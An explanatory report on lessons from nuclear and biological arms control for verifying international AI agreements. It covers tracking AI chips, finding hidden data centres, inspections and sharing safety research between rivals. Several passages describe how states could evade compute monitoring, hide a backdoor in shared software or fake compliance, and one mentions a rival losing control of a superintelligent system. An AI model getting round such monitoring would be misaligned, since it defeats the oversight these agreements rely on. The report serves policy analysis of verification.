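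Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, each side first declared its missiles and where it kept them. From July 1988, teams of ten had 60 days to compare these declarations with what they found at 130 Soviet and 31 American sites. Inspectors then watched the other side destroy its missiles and checked that bases reported as closed had actually closed. The Soviet Union eliminated 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, according to *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. The Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance* points out that the superpowers had never before agreed to reduce their nuclear arsenals.

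To discourage cheating after the first count, each side could also inspect at short notice. It was allowed 20 of these inspections a year for three years, then 15 a year for five years and 10 a year for another five, or 185 in all. The hosts learned the chosen site only when the inspectors declared it, and then had nine hours to take the inspectors there, as FAS describes in another chapter of the official history.

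Verification was hardest at Votkinsk, a closed city near the Urals. A factory there had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and was still assembling the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty permitted. The two had similar first stages and left the factory in similar canisters on similar railcars. One measurable difference was the length of the second stage, which was 2.87 metres on the SS-20 and 3.07 metres on the SS-25. According to FAS's *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, up to 30 American inspectors could watch the factory gate around the clock for as long as 13 years. They could weigh, measure and scan any railcar big enough to hold a banned missile, and eight times a year they could have a canister opened and look inside.

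The inspectors could not enter the factory, so the Soviet Union could prove that it was not shipping SS-20s without showing how it built the SS-25. The American government was just as protective. *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message*, a presidential message reproduced by FAS, says the short-notice inspections would also protect sensitive intelligence facilities and American and allied forces outside the treaty. The Soviet monitors were in Utah mainly for reciprocity, since the factory they watched had stopped making the motors for a banned American missile.

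The two governments had again agreed to limits they could verify. In 1972 they capped fixed missile launchers because they could count them by satellite. They could ban a mobile missile once they accepted inspectors.

### How the agreements ended

Verification did not guarantee that these agreements would last. In 1983, American satellites spotted a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the ABM Treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government admitted the breach in 1989 and later dismantled the radar. The United States still left the treaty in 2002, because it wanted to build defences against smaller nuclear states. The treaty allowed either side to withdraw on six months' notice.

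The INF Treaty had no end date, but its inspections ended in 2001, after only 13 years. In 2014 the American government accused Russia of violating the treaty with a ground-launched cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. Without inspections, the United States had to rely on its own intelligence, and Russia denied the charge. The State Department repeated its finding every year until 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. The United States withdrew in August 2019, which was the most obvious punishment available but also released Russia from the obligation it had allegedly broken.

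New START, signed in 2010, was the last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range nuclear forces. It capped deployed warheads at 1,550 on each side and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. When the treaty expired in February 2026, the two countries had no agreed limit on these weapons for the first time in decades. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported informal understanding that neither country would do anything drastic for six months.

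Little had replaced New START by late 2026. President Putin had offered to keep to the old limits for a year if the United States did the same, according to Vesti's *Гатилов: СНВ-3 не был продлен в феврале из-за позиции Вашингтона* (2026), a Russian state media report. The American government wanted a better agreement that included China, and six months after the treaty expired the two sides were not talking, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). In September a Kremlin spokesman said that talks should have begun "yesterday", according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026). In November the American ambassador to NATO raised the possibility of a treaty among all the nuclear powers, according to RIA Novosti's *В США допустили появление нового договора об ограничении вооружений*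 (2026). A treaty with more parties would be harder to negotiate than New START.

### What AI chips share with missiles

Chips are the component of advanced AI that most resembles missiles, because they are physical objects that only a few factories can make. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Inspectors at the chip factories could record each new chip, much as the Americans at Votkinsk checked railcars.

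Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the work of enforcing an AI agreement into three tasks: stopping monitored chips from breaking the rules, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding hidden chips. They think the first two are technically feasible. The third is the weak point. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's about 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that much of the remainder can be traced too, which would leave around a million unaccounted for.

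How easy a secret data centre is to find depends on its size. Koopmanschap and Barten measure size in equivalents of the H100, a widely used AI chip made by Nvidia. The estimates below assume that nobody is trying to disguise the building.

| Size in H100s | Power | Appearance from outside | Data centres at least this large | Can satellites identify it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling equipment unusually large for the building | About 335 to 1,325 | Usually |
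| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling like that of a hospital or hotel | Somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 | Much less reliably |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | About 10,000 to 30,000 | No |

A government might be able to hide even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though hiding one at the upper end of that range would be difficult.

These figures affect which limits are realistic. Among the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, the strictest would ban any training run of more than 10^24 calculations. A thousand H100s working at 40 per cent of their maximum speed could finish such a run in about a month, in a building that satellites might well miss. The loosest proposals set the limit at 10^27, which would take 100,000 H100s nearly ten months. As with SALT, the limit that is easiest to check leaves the most room for competition beneath it. Better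 algorithms also keep reducing the computing power needed for a given ability, so a limit that is safe today may later become unsafe, even if it can still be checked.

Because hidden data centres are hard to find, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) recommends tracking the chips themselves. In one method, a trusted computer sends a chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick enough reply proves that the chip is nearby. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) includes this method among checks that the American government could introduce with existing technology, and suggests using export controls to test methods for a later international agreement.

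Finding out what a located chip is computing is like telling an SS-20 from an SS-25, but without a second stage to measure. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six ways to check how a country uses thousands of chips over several months. Three of them are technical:

- Security features inside the chips could keep a record of their work.
- Devices on the cables could intercept the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work.
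- Power meters and other sensors could show how much computing took place, while inspectors reran samples of the declared work on separate, trusted machines to see whether the results matched.

The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Governments could begin using these fairly soon, but their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical checks until researchers make substantial progress on them. In 2026, then, a government could probably watch a rival's large, declared data centres and question the people who worked there, but it could not be confident about what every chip was computing.

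Governments have an advantage over companies in this kind of verification because they already have satellites and spies. Companies could still help by letting inspectors test these methods in their data centres, and Baker and colleagues propose voluntary pilot programmes for this.

### Models, algorithms and time

The deletion of a trained model would be harder to verify than the destruction of a missile. In May 1991 American inspectors watched the Soviet Union eliminate the last of its 654 SS-20 missiles, and both teams signed a report. A trained model consists of its weights, which are numbers set during training, and anyone with access to them can copy them as a file. An inspector who watched a company delete a model could not know whether a copy remained elsewhere.

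Inspectors under the INF Treaty used a detector to tell missile types apart by the neutrons they gave off, and experts from both sides could check its readings against an agreed standard. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts this with inspecting an AI model's weights, which would not necessarily show whether the model was dangerous. Research into how AI models work internally has not yet produced evidence that experts would accept in the same way.

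Algorithms are even harder to control, because a better training method may begin as an idea and a small experiment. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers developed about half of those innovations with the computing power of fewer than eight H100 chips, which is too little for any known method to detect reliably.

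Scher sees some reasons for optimism. Ideas that work in small experiments often fail at full scale, and full-scale tests take many more chips. Perhaps only tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the most capable models, so inspectors could concentrate on those people. His 28 possible measures include rewards for whistleblowers, auditors stationed inside AI companies, and AI programs that search a company's code for forbidden research and report only violations. He also expects that outlawing such research would deter most people. But AI systems may soon do much of the research, and they are easier to copy and hide than human experts.

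A pause in AI development can also become harder to enforce the longer it lasts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and one six months behind. If the follower secretly resumed work at full speed at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up, which would give the leader time to discover this and respond. But both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, so a follower that secretly resumed work after two years could catch up in less than six months.

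As this period shrinks, deterring a secret restart takes more monitoring, until the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. In Gan's example this happens after 18.9 months. If both countries also carried out verified safety research, the agreement could last 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring would extend it to 31.8 months. Doubling that cost would make the agreement unworkable from the start. These figures describe an invented scenario and are not forecasts. The INF Treaty allowed fewer inspections as the years passed, but in Gan's model the need for monitoring grows, which suggests that an AI pause would need a different inspection schedule. Limiting the production of new chips during the pause should slow this growth, and according to Koopmanschap and Barten, chip production is one of the easier things to monitor.

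### The case against arms control for AGI

Vaynman and Volpe, who proposed the AI cartel in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control. Civilian and military uses of AI look almost the same, so inspectors would need to see a great deal to tell them apart. AI is also spreading through the whole economy and the armed forces, so that much access could expose a country's military weaknesses and industrial secrets. Nuclear inspections were more acceptable because they stayed within a narrow industry, and an inspector in a nuclear power plant learns little about the host's tanks or aircraft.

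Vaynman and Volpe reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. They think the harm to security from opening up AI systems would outweigh the benefit of mutual restraint, even if political relations improved.

Baker and colleagues offer a partial answer with methods meant to confirm a specific claim, such as that a model passed a required test, without giving inspectors the model, its code or its training data. Similarly, inspectors at the Votkinsk gate could measure what came out of the plant but were kept away from what went on inside. The methods cover only very large uses of computing power, so most civilian and military AI would stay out of view. However, some of the equipment does not exist yet, and each government would have to trust that the other had not tampered with it.

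Vaynman and Volpe show that military and civilian versions of a technology can become easier to tell apart. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed nuclear missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they had put the missiles in hardened underground silos, while the space rockets stayed above ground, which made the two easy to distinguish. Governments could make similar choices about AI, for instance by running military systems on separate hardware.

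The dead zone probably describes limits on how armies use AI better than it describes limits on training the largest models. A huge training run needs a building full of chips, which others have some chance of finding. Following the understanding between Trump and Xi that humans should take part in military decisions involving AI leaves no such trace. An outsider cannot see whether an officer weighed a decision or simply approved what the software recommended.

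## The Biological Weapons Convention and the secret Soviet programme

In April 1972, about six weeks before the SALT talks ended, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the whole class of weapons. The SALT negotiators limited only what satellites could count, but satellites cannot detect biological weapons, and the convention has no inspectors. The Soviet government had just decided to expand its own biological weapons programme when it signed.

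### Why the convention has no inspections

President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in November 1969 without waiting for a treaty. Britain, which had also given up its programme, proposed a ban on biological weapons alone. Negotiators had always dealt with biological and chemical weapons together until then, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), written testimony to Congress by a historian of the programme. The British proposal would have required countries to declare every site with a potential use in biological weapons and to admit international inspectors (*Nobody is checking on bioweapons violations*, Asia Times, 2021).

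The Soviet Union opposed the proposal until 1971, then accepted it on condition that the inspections were dropped. The American and British governments agreed because they thought Soviet membership was essential. The final text also left out Britain's proposed ban on research. The Americans probably found these concessions easier than they would have in a missile treaty. They had already decided to give up biological weapons whatever anyone else did, and they still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

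Members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. The UN's disarmament office (UNODA) gives the official wording on its page *Biological Weapons Convention*. A member can therefore legally grow bacteria to make a vaccine but not grow the same bacteria to make a weapon. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union, as a permanent member, could veto any investigation. The convention took effect in March 1975 and now has 189 members, according to UNODA.

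### A weapons programme inside a drug company

The Central Committee of the Soviet Communist Party approved a massive expansion of the programme at the end of 1971. Much of the new work went to Biopreparat, which was officially a civilian producer of medicines and vaccines. FAS's *Biopreparat* dates the organisation's founding to 1973, though other accounts give April 1974. The organisation had about 40 research and production sites, including a dozen major complexes. Its cover story was partly true, since roughly half its staff worked on cures and antidotes while the other half developed weapons.

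The ministries of defence, agriculture and health ran the rest of the programme. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 facilities, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts nearly 50 under civilian cover and five military ones. At least seven or eight plants were kept ready for a major war, and together they could have begun producing biological agents by the thousands of tons within a year of being ordered to. Soviet scientists also used the new methods of molecular genetics, whose risks Western biologists discussed at the Asilomar conference in 1975.

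The American government may have accidentally encouraged the Soviet programme. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological weapons. After Nixon's announcement, a double agent passed on messages that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive programme. The National Security Council learned of this in early 1971, and the messages had stopped by the middle of that year.

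According to the Bangor Daily News article *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), Leitenberg's history with Raymond Zilinskas suggests that this deception may have led the Soviet Union to produce more anthrax. In his testimony, however, Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former officials that the deception did not affect the decision to violate the convention. If the British inspections had survived, the United States could at least have shown Soviet visitors that its weapons plants had closed.

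### How the truth came out

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and at least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Other governments suspected a weapons accident but had no right to inspect the plant. In 1992 a team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson was finally able to investigate in the city. They found that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the plant.

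The first detailed account of the programme came from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a major laboratory, who defected to Britain in October 1989, more than 14 years after the convention took effect. Other scientists later defected or published memoirs, but Zilinskas points out that they revealed only the supposedly civilian part. The defence ministry ran the larger and more important part in strict secrecy. Even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to learn how the leadership made decisions, according to National Defense University Press (2016).

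The American and British governments asked the Soviet government in March 1990 to end the programme, and raised it as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991. President Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed, although Politburo documents show that he knew about it. He did not know everything, because military officials habitually lied to him. His successor, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the programme in 1992 under American pressure. He promised to abolish it and dismiss the officials who had run it, but they kept their posts.

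In September 1992 Russia agreed to open its military biological sites to visits. Its negotiators then obstructed the talks on arranging the visits, and the talks ended in 1996. Outsiders did get access to the Biopreparat and agriculture ministry sites, through American and European aid programmes to convert them to civilian work. Three military laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg testified in 2014.

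This history bears on two of the five questions, punishment and the ability to commit. Exposure did not lead to a penalty severe enough to end the programme, and aid opened more laboratories than accusations did. Yeltsin's promise depended on officials who did not want to keep it. A president who promised to limit AI could meet the same resistance from military agencies.

### The failed protocol

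In 1994 the convention's members set up a group to negotiate a legally binding protocol, an additional agreement to make compliance easier to check. The negotiations lasted from 1995 to 2001. The draft had three main elements, as Tucker, in *Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) Compliance Protocol*, explains:

- Countries would declare facilities and activities that could serve both peaceful and military purposes.
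- Inspectors would make routine visits to declared facilities without needing any evidence of a violation.
- A member could request a short-notice investigation of a suspicious facility, an alleged attack or an unusual outbreak of disease.

The last of these would have covered an outbreak like the one in Sverdlovsk. The negotiators hoped to deter cheating by making a secret programme harder to hide, but they did not expect inspectors to detect cheating as reliably as they could under nuclear or chemical treaties.

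On July 25, 2001, the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced that his government could not support the draft protocol "even with changes", the Arms Control Association reported. In the *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), he argued that it would not improve the ability to verify compliance and would put "national security and confidential business information at risk". The other countries decided not to conclude the protocol without the United States, according to *BWC AHG Struggles For A Way Forward* (Rissanen, 2001). The United States had one of the world's largest biotechnology industries, so a protocol without it would have left out many of the most relevant sites.

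The American objections were that inspectors would see too little to catch a cheat but enough to steal a trade secret. Both could be true, even though they seem to conflict, because a government with a secret programme has time to remove the evidence, while an honest company shows inspectors its production methods.

### What the companies did

American drug and biotechnology companies had opposed routine visits for years. The heads of their trade associations warned that such visits posed "significant risks to the inspected company's research and development efforts", in a statement quoted by Brown (2021), a US Commerce Department official. They preferred extensive declarations, with inspections only when one country accused another, according to Seachrist in the trade publication BioWorld. A badly handled visit to a Pfizer site, which the State Department coordinated in 1994, had made the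 industry more wary of inspectors.

The industry also demanded "managed access", under which a site's owner can limit what inspectors see. This helped weaken the proposed inspections and gave American officials more reason to doubt that they would work. Companies can therefore help defeat an agreement between states without persuading any government to oppose it openly, because it may be enough to weaken the inspections until the agreement no longer seems worth having.

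However, the companies were not mainly responsible for the American rejection. The Defense Department and the CIA had their own objections, and officials feared that inspectors would compromise legitimate research on defences against biological weapons. Some other governments were also refusing to agree until the negotiators met their demands, so the talks might have failed anyway. The case shows that private interests can block an agreement between states when powerful parts of a government share their doubts, but not that companies could have done this alone.

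American chemical companies, by contrast, helped design the monitoring procedures for the Chemical Weapons Convention, according to CSIS, a Washington think tank. CSIS later invited more than a dozen senior scientists and managers from the drug and biotechnology industries to plan trial inspections for biological weapons. Their participation suggests that those industries objected partly to the kind of inspection proposed.

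### The talks in 2025 and 2026

Members returned to verification in 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the convention. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Russia called the idea "brilliant", according to *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025). Fluegel saw a political opening after decades of American reluctance, but reported that no expert expected AI to solve verification alone.

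Little came of the proposal. The American government submitted no paper on it, and American officials barely discussed verification at an event in Geneva that December, according to *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a post on the disarmament blog The Trench. The working group failed to finish its report that month, and Russia blocked the agenda of the annual meeting that followed.

CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) records that delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5 per cent of the draft report by the end of the August 2026 session. But the group decides by consensus, and agreement on individual paragraphs does not bind anyone if the whole report fails. Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions, and the United States questioned wording about "legally-binding" verification. An Italian ambassador who had chaired the 2022 conference warned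 that without agreement the process "risks imploding".

The final session opened on December 7, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates to reach consensus that week, according to *AI boosting biological weapons threat* in Hürriyet Daily News. Even a successful report would recommend new bodies for scientific advice and international cooperation, and further talks on verification, but would not create inspections. James Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, thinks calls for an international agreement on the use of AI to make biological weapons are "disconnected from reality".

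Observers disagree about how much the convention has achieved without inspections. CBW Events gives it much of the credit for keeping biological weapons from becoming widespread. Tucker estimated in about 2002 that the number of countries that had or were seeking them had grown from five in 1975 to roughly a dozen. Most members have probably kept their promise, but many may never have wanted these weapons, so their compliance is weak evidence that a similar ban would restrain governments that badly wanted more powerful AI.

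### How far the comparison holds for AI

Tucker gives several reasons biological weapons are hard to police. Small amounts can matter militarily, whereas an army needs chemical weapons by the ton. Vaccine makers have good reasons to keep dangerous germs, so inspectors may have to judge what a scientist intends. A modern plant can produce a significant quantity within days and clean its equipment within hours, leaving little for inspectors to find.

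Training a frontier AI model is slower and much more conspicuous than making weapons in a vaccine plant, since the largest runs occupy big data centres for months. Inspectors would therefore have far more time to discover such a run.

However, a facility's size alone would not be enough to expose a violation. Biopreparat's dozen major complexes were also large, and the Soviet Union hid their purpose rather than the buildings. A government could similarly train a forbidden model in a data centre that openly served hospitals and banks.

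An AI agreement could reduce this problem by limiting the computing used in a training run, whatever its purpose. Inspectors would have to measure the computing but would not need to judge intentions, which they often would have to do under the Biological Weapons Convention. Such a limit would also stop large training runs for harmless purposes, and its usefulness depends on monitoring methods that a determined state could still evade in 2026.

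AI resembles biology much more closely once training ends, because copying a finished model does not require a large site. Running a copy takes far fewer chips than training did, so satellites might miss it. If the developer publishes the model, no government can recall every copy. An agreement that relies on large, visible sites therefore has to take effect before training ends, and the parties also have to protect finished models from theft.

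Much AI research also resembles laboratory biology because it needs few chips and can serve both defence and attack. For example, a team that tests whether a model can break into computer networks may learn how to make it better at breaking in. A ban on dangerous AI research would face much the same difficulty as the ban on biological weapons research that negotiators dropped in 1971.

The companies' objection may be stronger for AI. Inspectors in a drug factory might learn part of a production process, but a stolen model would give a rival the finished product. American and Chinese developers would both have good reason to resist inspectors from the other country in their data centres. Governments that want such inspections would do better to have the companies help design and test them before treaty talks begin, as the chemical industry did, than to present the companies with a finished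 text.

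## Sharing safety technology with a rival: nuclear locks, fusion and AI

A government can make a rival safer by explaining how to prevent an accident, without a treaty or inspectors. The United States did this in the early 1960s with a lock for nuclear weapons. A few years earlier, Soviet physicists had begun to share their research on fusion energy with the West. In each case, someone had to judge what else the rival might learn from the shared information.

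### Locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock inside a nuclear weapon. The weapon will not arm until someone enters the right code, so a soldier or thief who gets hold of it cannot set it off without the code. American officials first wanted PALs for the weapons stationed with NATO allies in Europe. They worried that an ally might seize a weapon or a disturbed soldier might try to fire one, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified American documents.

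President Kennedy stopped supplying further nuclear weapons to the NATO allies until there were plans to fit the locks. The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) contains his June 6 order to buy locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held the weapons.

In the early 1960s the United States shared the basic designs of its nuclear weapon locks, called permissive action links (PALs), with the Soviet Union. It did so because a Soviet officer who fired a missile without orders could start a nuclear war, so locks on Soviet weapons would protect Americans too. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) recounts this and gives two reasons why it was possible. Both governments saw a clear benefit in preventing accidental escalation, and early PALs were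 simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons. It is hard to tell how much difference the designs made, because Soviet leaders already wanted tight control over their own warheads.

American officials later refused the same help to two other countries. In the early 1990s, the Clinton administration decided not to share PALs with China because sharing them might teach Chinese engineers too much about American warheads. After the September 2001 attacks, the Bush administration helped Pakistan guard its arsenal but withheld PALs. American law restricted such transfers, and some officials again feared revealing too much. Pakistani officials suspected that an American lock might contain a hidden switch for disabling their weapons.

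In his 2024 article *Keep Your Enemies Safer*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that these decisions depended on how much sensitive detail the two sides had to exchange to make a safety technology work, which varies between technologies. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) summarizes his two main factors as the complexity of the technology and the trust between the parties. Rivals can share a simple device as an idea, but a complex one requires their engineers to work together closely, and each side risks exposing its secrets. The danger of an unauthorized launch cannot explain the decisions, because many American experts considered Pakistan's arsenal among the most vulnerable to terrorists, which should have made Pakistan a strong candidate for help.

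PALs became harder to share as they became more complex and secure. The early ones were little more than combination locks. Engineers put later versions deep inside the warhead, where a thief could not easily bypass them, and designed some to disable the weapon after too many wrong codes. To help another country fit such a lock, an American engineer would have to discuss how a warhead's arming system works, and the other country would have to describe its own design.

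Writers on AI now often cite the early exchange as a precedent. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) uses it to explore how the United States and China could cooperate without spreading American technology. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that no state would benefit if a rival lost control of a superintelligent system, so every state has a reason to share ways of keeping AI under control. Sharing them would also signal that a state did not want a race. But the United States had much the same interest in the safety of Chinese and Pakistani nuclear weapons and still withheld the locks. If a method for controlling AI depends on the details of a particular model, its developer may be just as reluctant to explain it.

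### Fusion research without a military use

Nuclear fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei. In the early 1950s, governments kept their fusion research secret, partly because it promised a cheap way to make plutonium for bombs. *History of Fusion* (Chuyanov, 2009) explains the reasoning. Making plutonium requires spare neutrons. A fission reactor releases about 200 million electronvolts of energy for each spare neutron, while a fusion machine would release about 17.5 million. Since a reactor's cost usually rises with its power, fusion plutonium looked about ten times cheaper.

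By 1956 the Soviet Union had found other ways to make enough plutonium, and its armed forces had lost interest in fusion reactors. Controlled fusion had also proved much harder than expected. According to Chuyanov, a physicist who worked in the Soviet programme, these were among the reasons Igor Kurchatov, the head of Soviet nuclear research, persuaded Khrushchev to end the secrecy.

Kurchatov accompanied Khrushchev to Britain in April 1956 and lectured at Harwell, the centre of British nuclear research. He described the past six years of Soviet research to about 300 physicists, with equations, diagrams and photographs of the experiments. The audience learned that Soviet scientists had followed much the same path as the British and Americans, according to *60 years ago*, an article by ITER, the international fusion project that eventually grew out of these contacts. Kurchatov could therefore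 be open without giving up much of a lead.

He did not explicitly propose collaboration, but his openness put pressure on others to reciprocate. On May 2 the MP William Warbey asked in the House of Commons whether Britain could now publish equivalent information (Hansard, 1956). Many Western officials were more suspicious, and some, especially in the United States, thought the lecture was a trick to make naive physicists reveal state secrets. Governments only lifted the secrecy fully in September 1958, at a United Nations conference in Geneva where the leading researchers from both sides finally met.

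A decade later, at a 1968 conference in Novosibirsk, Soviet physicists announced that their T-3 machine had heated plasma, a gas of charged particles, to 10 million degrees and confined it for more than 10 milliseconds. This was about ten times better than any other machine had managed. T-3 was a tokamak, a ring-shaped device that holds plasma with magnetic fields. Western researchers doubted the figures, so Lev Artsimovich, who led the Soviet research, invited scientists from Britain's Culham laboratory to check them.

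The British team took five tonnes of equipment to Moscow in the spring of 1969. They had to open up the tokamak and fit windows so that they could measure the plasma's temperature from the way it scattered laser light. By early August they had taken measurements in 88 experiments, and most of the temperatures were around 10 million degrees, according to ITER's *Off to Russia with a thermometer*. Princeton immediately decided to convert one of its machines into a tokamak, and laboratories in several other countries adopted the design. Chuyanov went to Culham in exchange for the British team.

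The British had in effect carried out an inspection that their hosts wanted to succeed. Soviet officials later kept American inspectors out of the missile factory at Votkinsk, but Artsimovich let foreigners modify his machine because he wanted them to believe his results. A developer that says its model is safe may have a similar reason to welcome outside testers. Visitors can still see more than their hosts intend. One of the British scientists recalled that some of the equipment looked unusually sophisticated and that they took it to be military.

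Larger tokamaks performed better but cost more, and researchers could not build a small, cheap model of a fusion reactor, so governments had a financial reason to cooperate. An international design group first met in Vienna in 1978, and Reagan and Gorbachev proposed a joint effort at their Geneva summit in 1985. The United States left the resulting ITER project in the late 1990s, and the remaining partners scaled down the design. The United States had rejoined by November 2006, when it signed the ITER agreement with China, Europe, India, Japan, Korea and Russia.

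ITER has been an inefficient way to develop a technology. Bucknall and colleagues point out that it is nine years behind schedule and that private fusion companies may overtake it. Its slowness was tolerable because nobody expected to win a war or dominate a market with fusion in the near future. Western politicians agreed to collaborate in the 1950s once they accepted that the research was basic science and posed no military threat. Much AI research, by contrast, can improve a commercial product within months and has obvious military uses. Governments that want to repeat the success of fusion collaboration therefore have to look for the parts of AI safety research that would help a rival least.

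### Which AI research is safest to share

Bucknall and colleagues looked for such parts by identifying four risks of cooperating with a rival on technical AI safety:

- **Raising the frontier.** The research could make the most capable AI systems more powerful, including in harmful ways.
- **Helping the rival catch up.** The rival could gain more from the results, or from the knowledge and resources it receives along the way.
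- **Revealing other secrets.** Researchers who study how AI could attack a country's digital infrastructure, for example, may need to know how that infrastructure works.
- **Creating opportunities for harm.** A partner could misuse shared computers or hide a backdoor, a secret means of access, in software that both sides will use.

A joint safety project could accidentally advance AI in general, as ordinary research across borders has done deliberately. In 2015 a team at Microsoft Research Asia, which the American company had set up in China, introduced deep residual networks, a design that greatly advanced AI everywhere.

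They then rated four areas of research for each risk:

| Area | Raising the frontier | Helping the rival catch up | Revealing other secrets | Creating opportunities for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
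| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

The ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements. None is above moderate, and Bucknall and colleagues stress that rivals should not necessarily avoid the riskier areas.

Protocols are written procedures and standards, such as a common definition of an AI incident or rules for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release. They are the safest area for cooperation because they mostly record existing knowledge in an agreed form, and rivals can write them without access to each other's AI systems. The main danger is political, since governments and companies have sometimes used international standards to promote their own interests, and political pressure could also make the protocols less scientific.

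Research on verification also does little to improve AI, because its purpose is to confirm existing claims. For instance, a method for measuring how much computing a training run used does not improve the resulting model. The parties can also limit in advance what a method reveals. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, which lets its members fly over each other's territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution.

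Designing a monitoring device for AI chips with a rival still carries some risks, because the work could require detailed knowledge of the chips and the partner could build in a way to fake its own compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the technology in public and paying outsiders to find flaws. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, a Cold War precedent, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites.

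Infrastructure includes software for testing models and computers for large experiments. Some of it is harmless, but a shared computing centre could help a rival build more powerful AI, though the partners would have some chance of noticing this since they would all use the centre.

Evaluations measure what a model can do and how it behaves. Bucknall and colleagues considered them harder to cooperate on than protocols or verification, but Washington and Beijing have since chosen them for their planned exchange of testing methods. Whether that was unwise depends on the test. Sharing a test for false or biased answers reveals little, but a test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon draws on knowledge that governments try to keep secret.

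Bucknall and colleagues deliberately left out the benefits of cooperating in each area, so their ranking offers governments limited guidance. Protocols are safe to share largely because they contain little new knowledge. Two countries could agree on when a developer must stop training a dangerous model without either knowing how to make the model safe. Verification would make a restraint agreement easier to keep, but it would not prevent an accident in a project that complied.

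*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) builds on this work by identifying "areas of mutual interest", in which competitors can share research with little harm to their own interests. These include risk thresholds, some verification methods and some evaluations. The more than 100 contributors came from 13 countries and included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei. The breadth of the group is encouraging, but its members could agree on a list of priorities without handing over any research.

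Rivals can also work towards the same goal separately. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish collaboration, or doing the work together, from coordination, or pursuing a common aim independently. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) recommends "AI safety in parallel", which he calls modest and pragmatic but vital. Working separately largely avoids the risk of backdoors and spying, but rivals lose much of the trust they could build by checking each other's results, as the British did in Moscow.

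American and Chinese academics and companies have so far found it easier to cooperate than their governments have. According to Bucknall and colleagues, American researchers' most frequent foreign co-authors on AI safety papers since 2017 have been Chinese, although most of the American work has no foreign co-authors. Academics often want a colleague's expertise, and companies want access to a market, so neither depends on good relations between their governments. But they may overlook risks that a government would notice.

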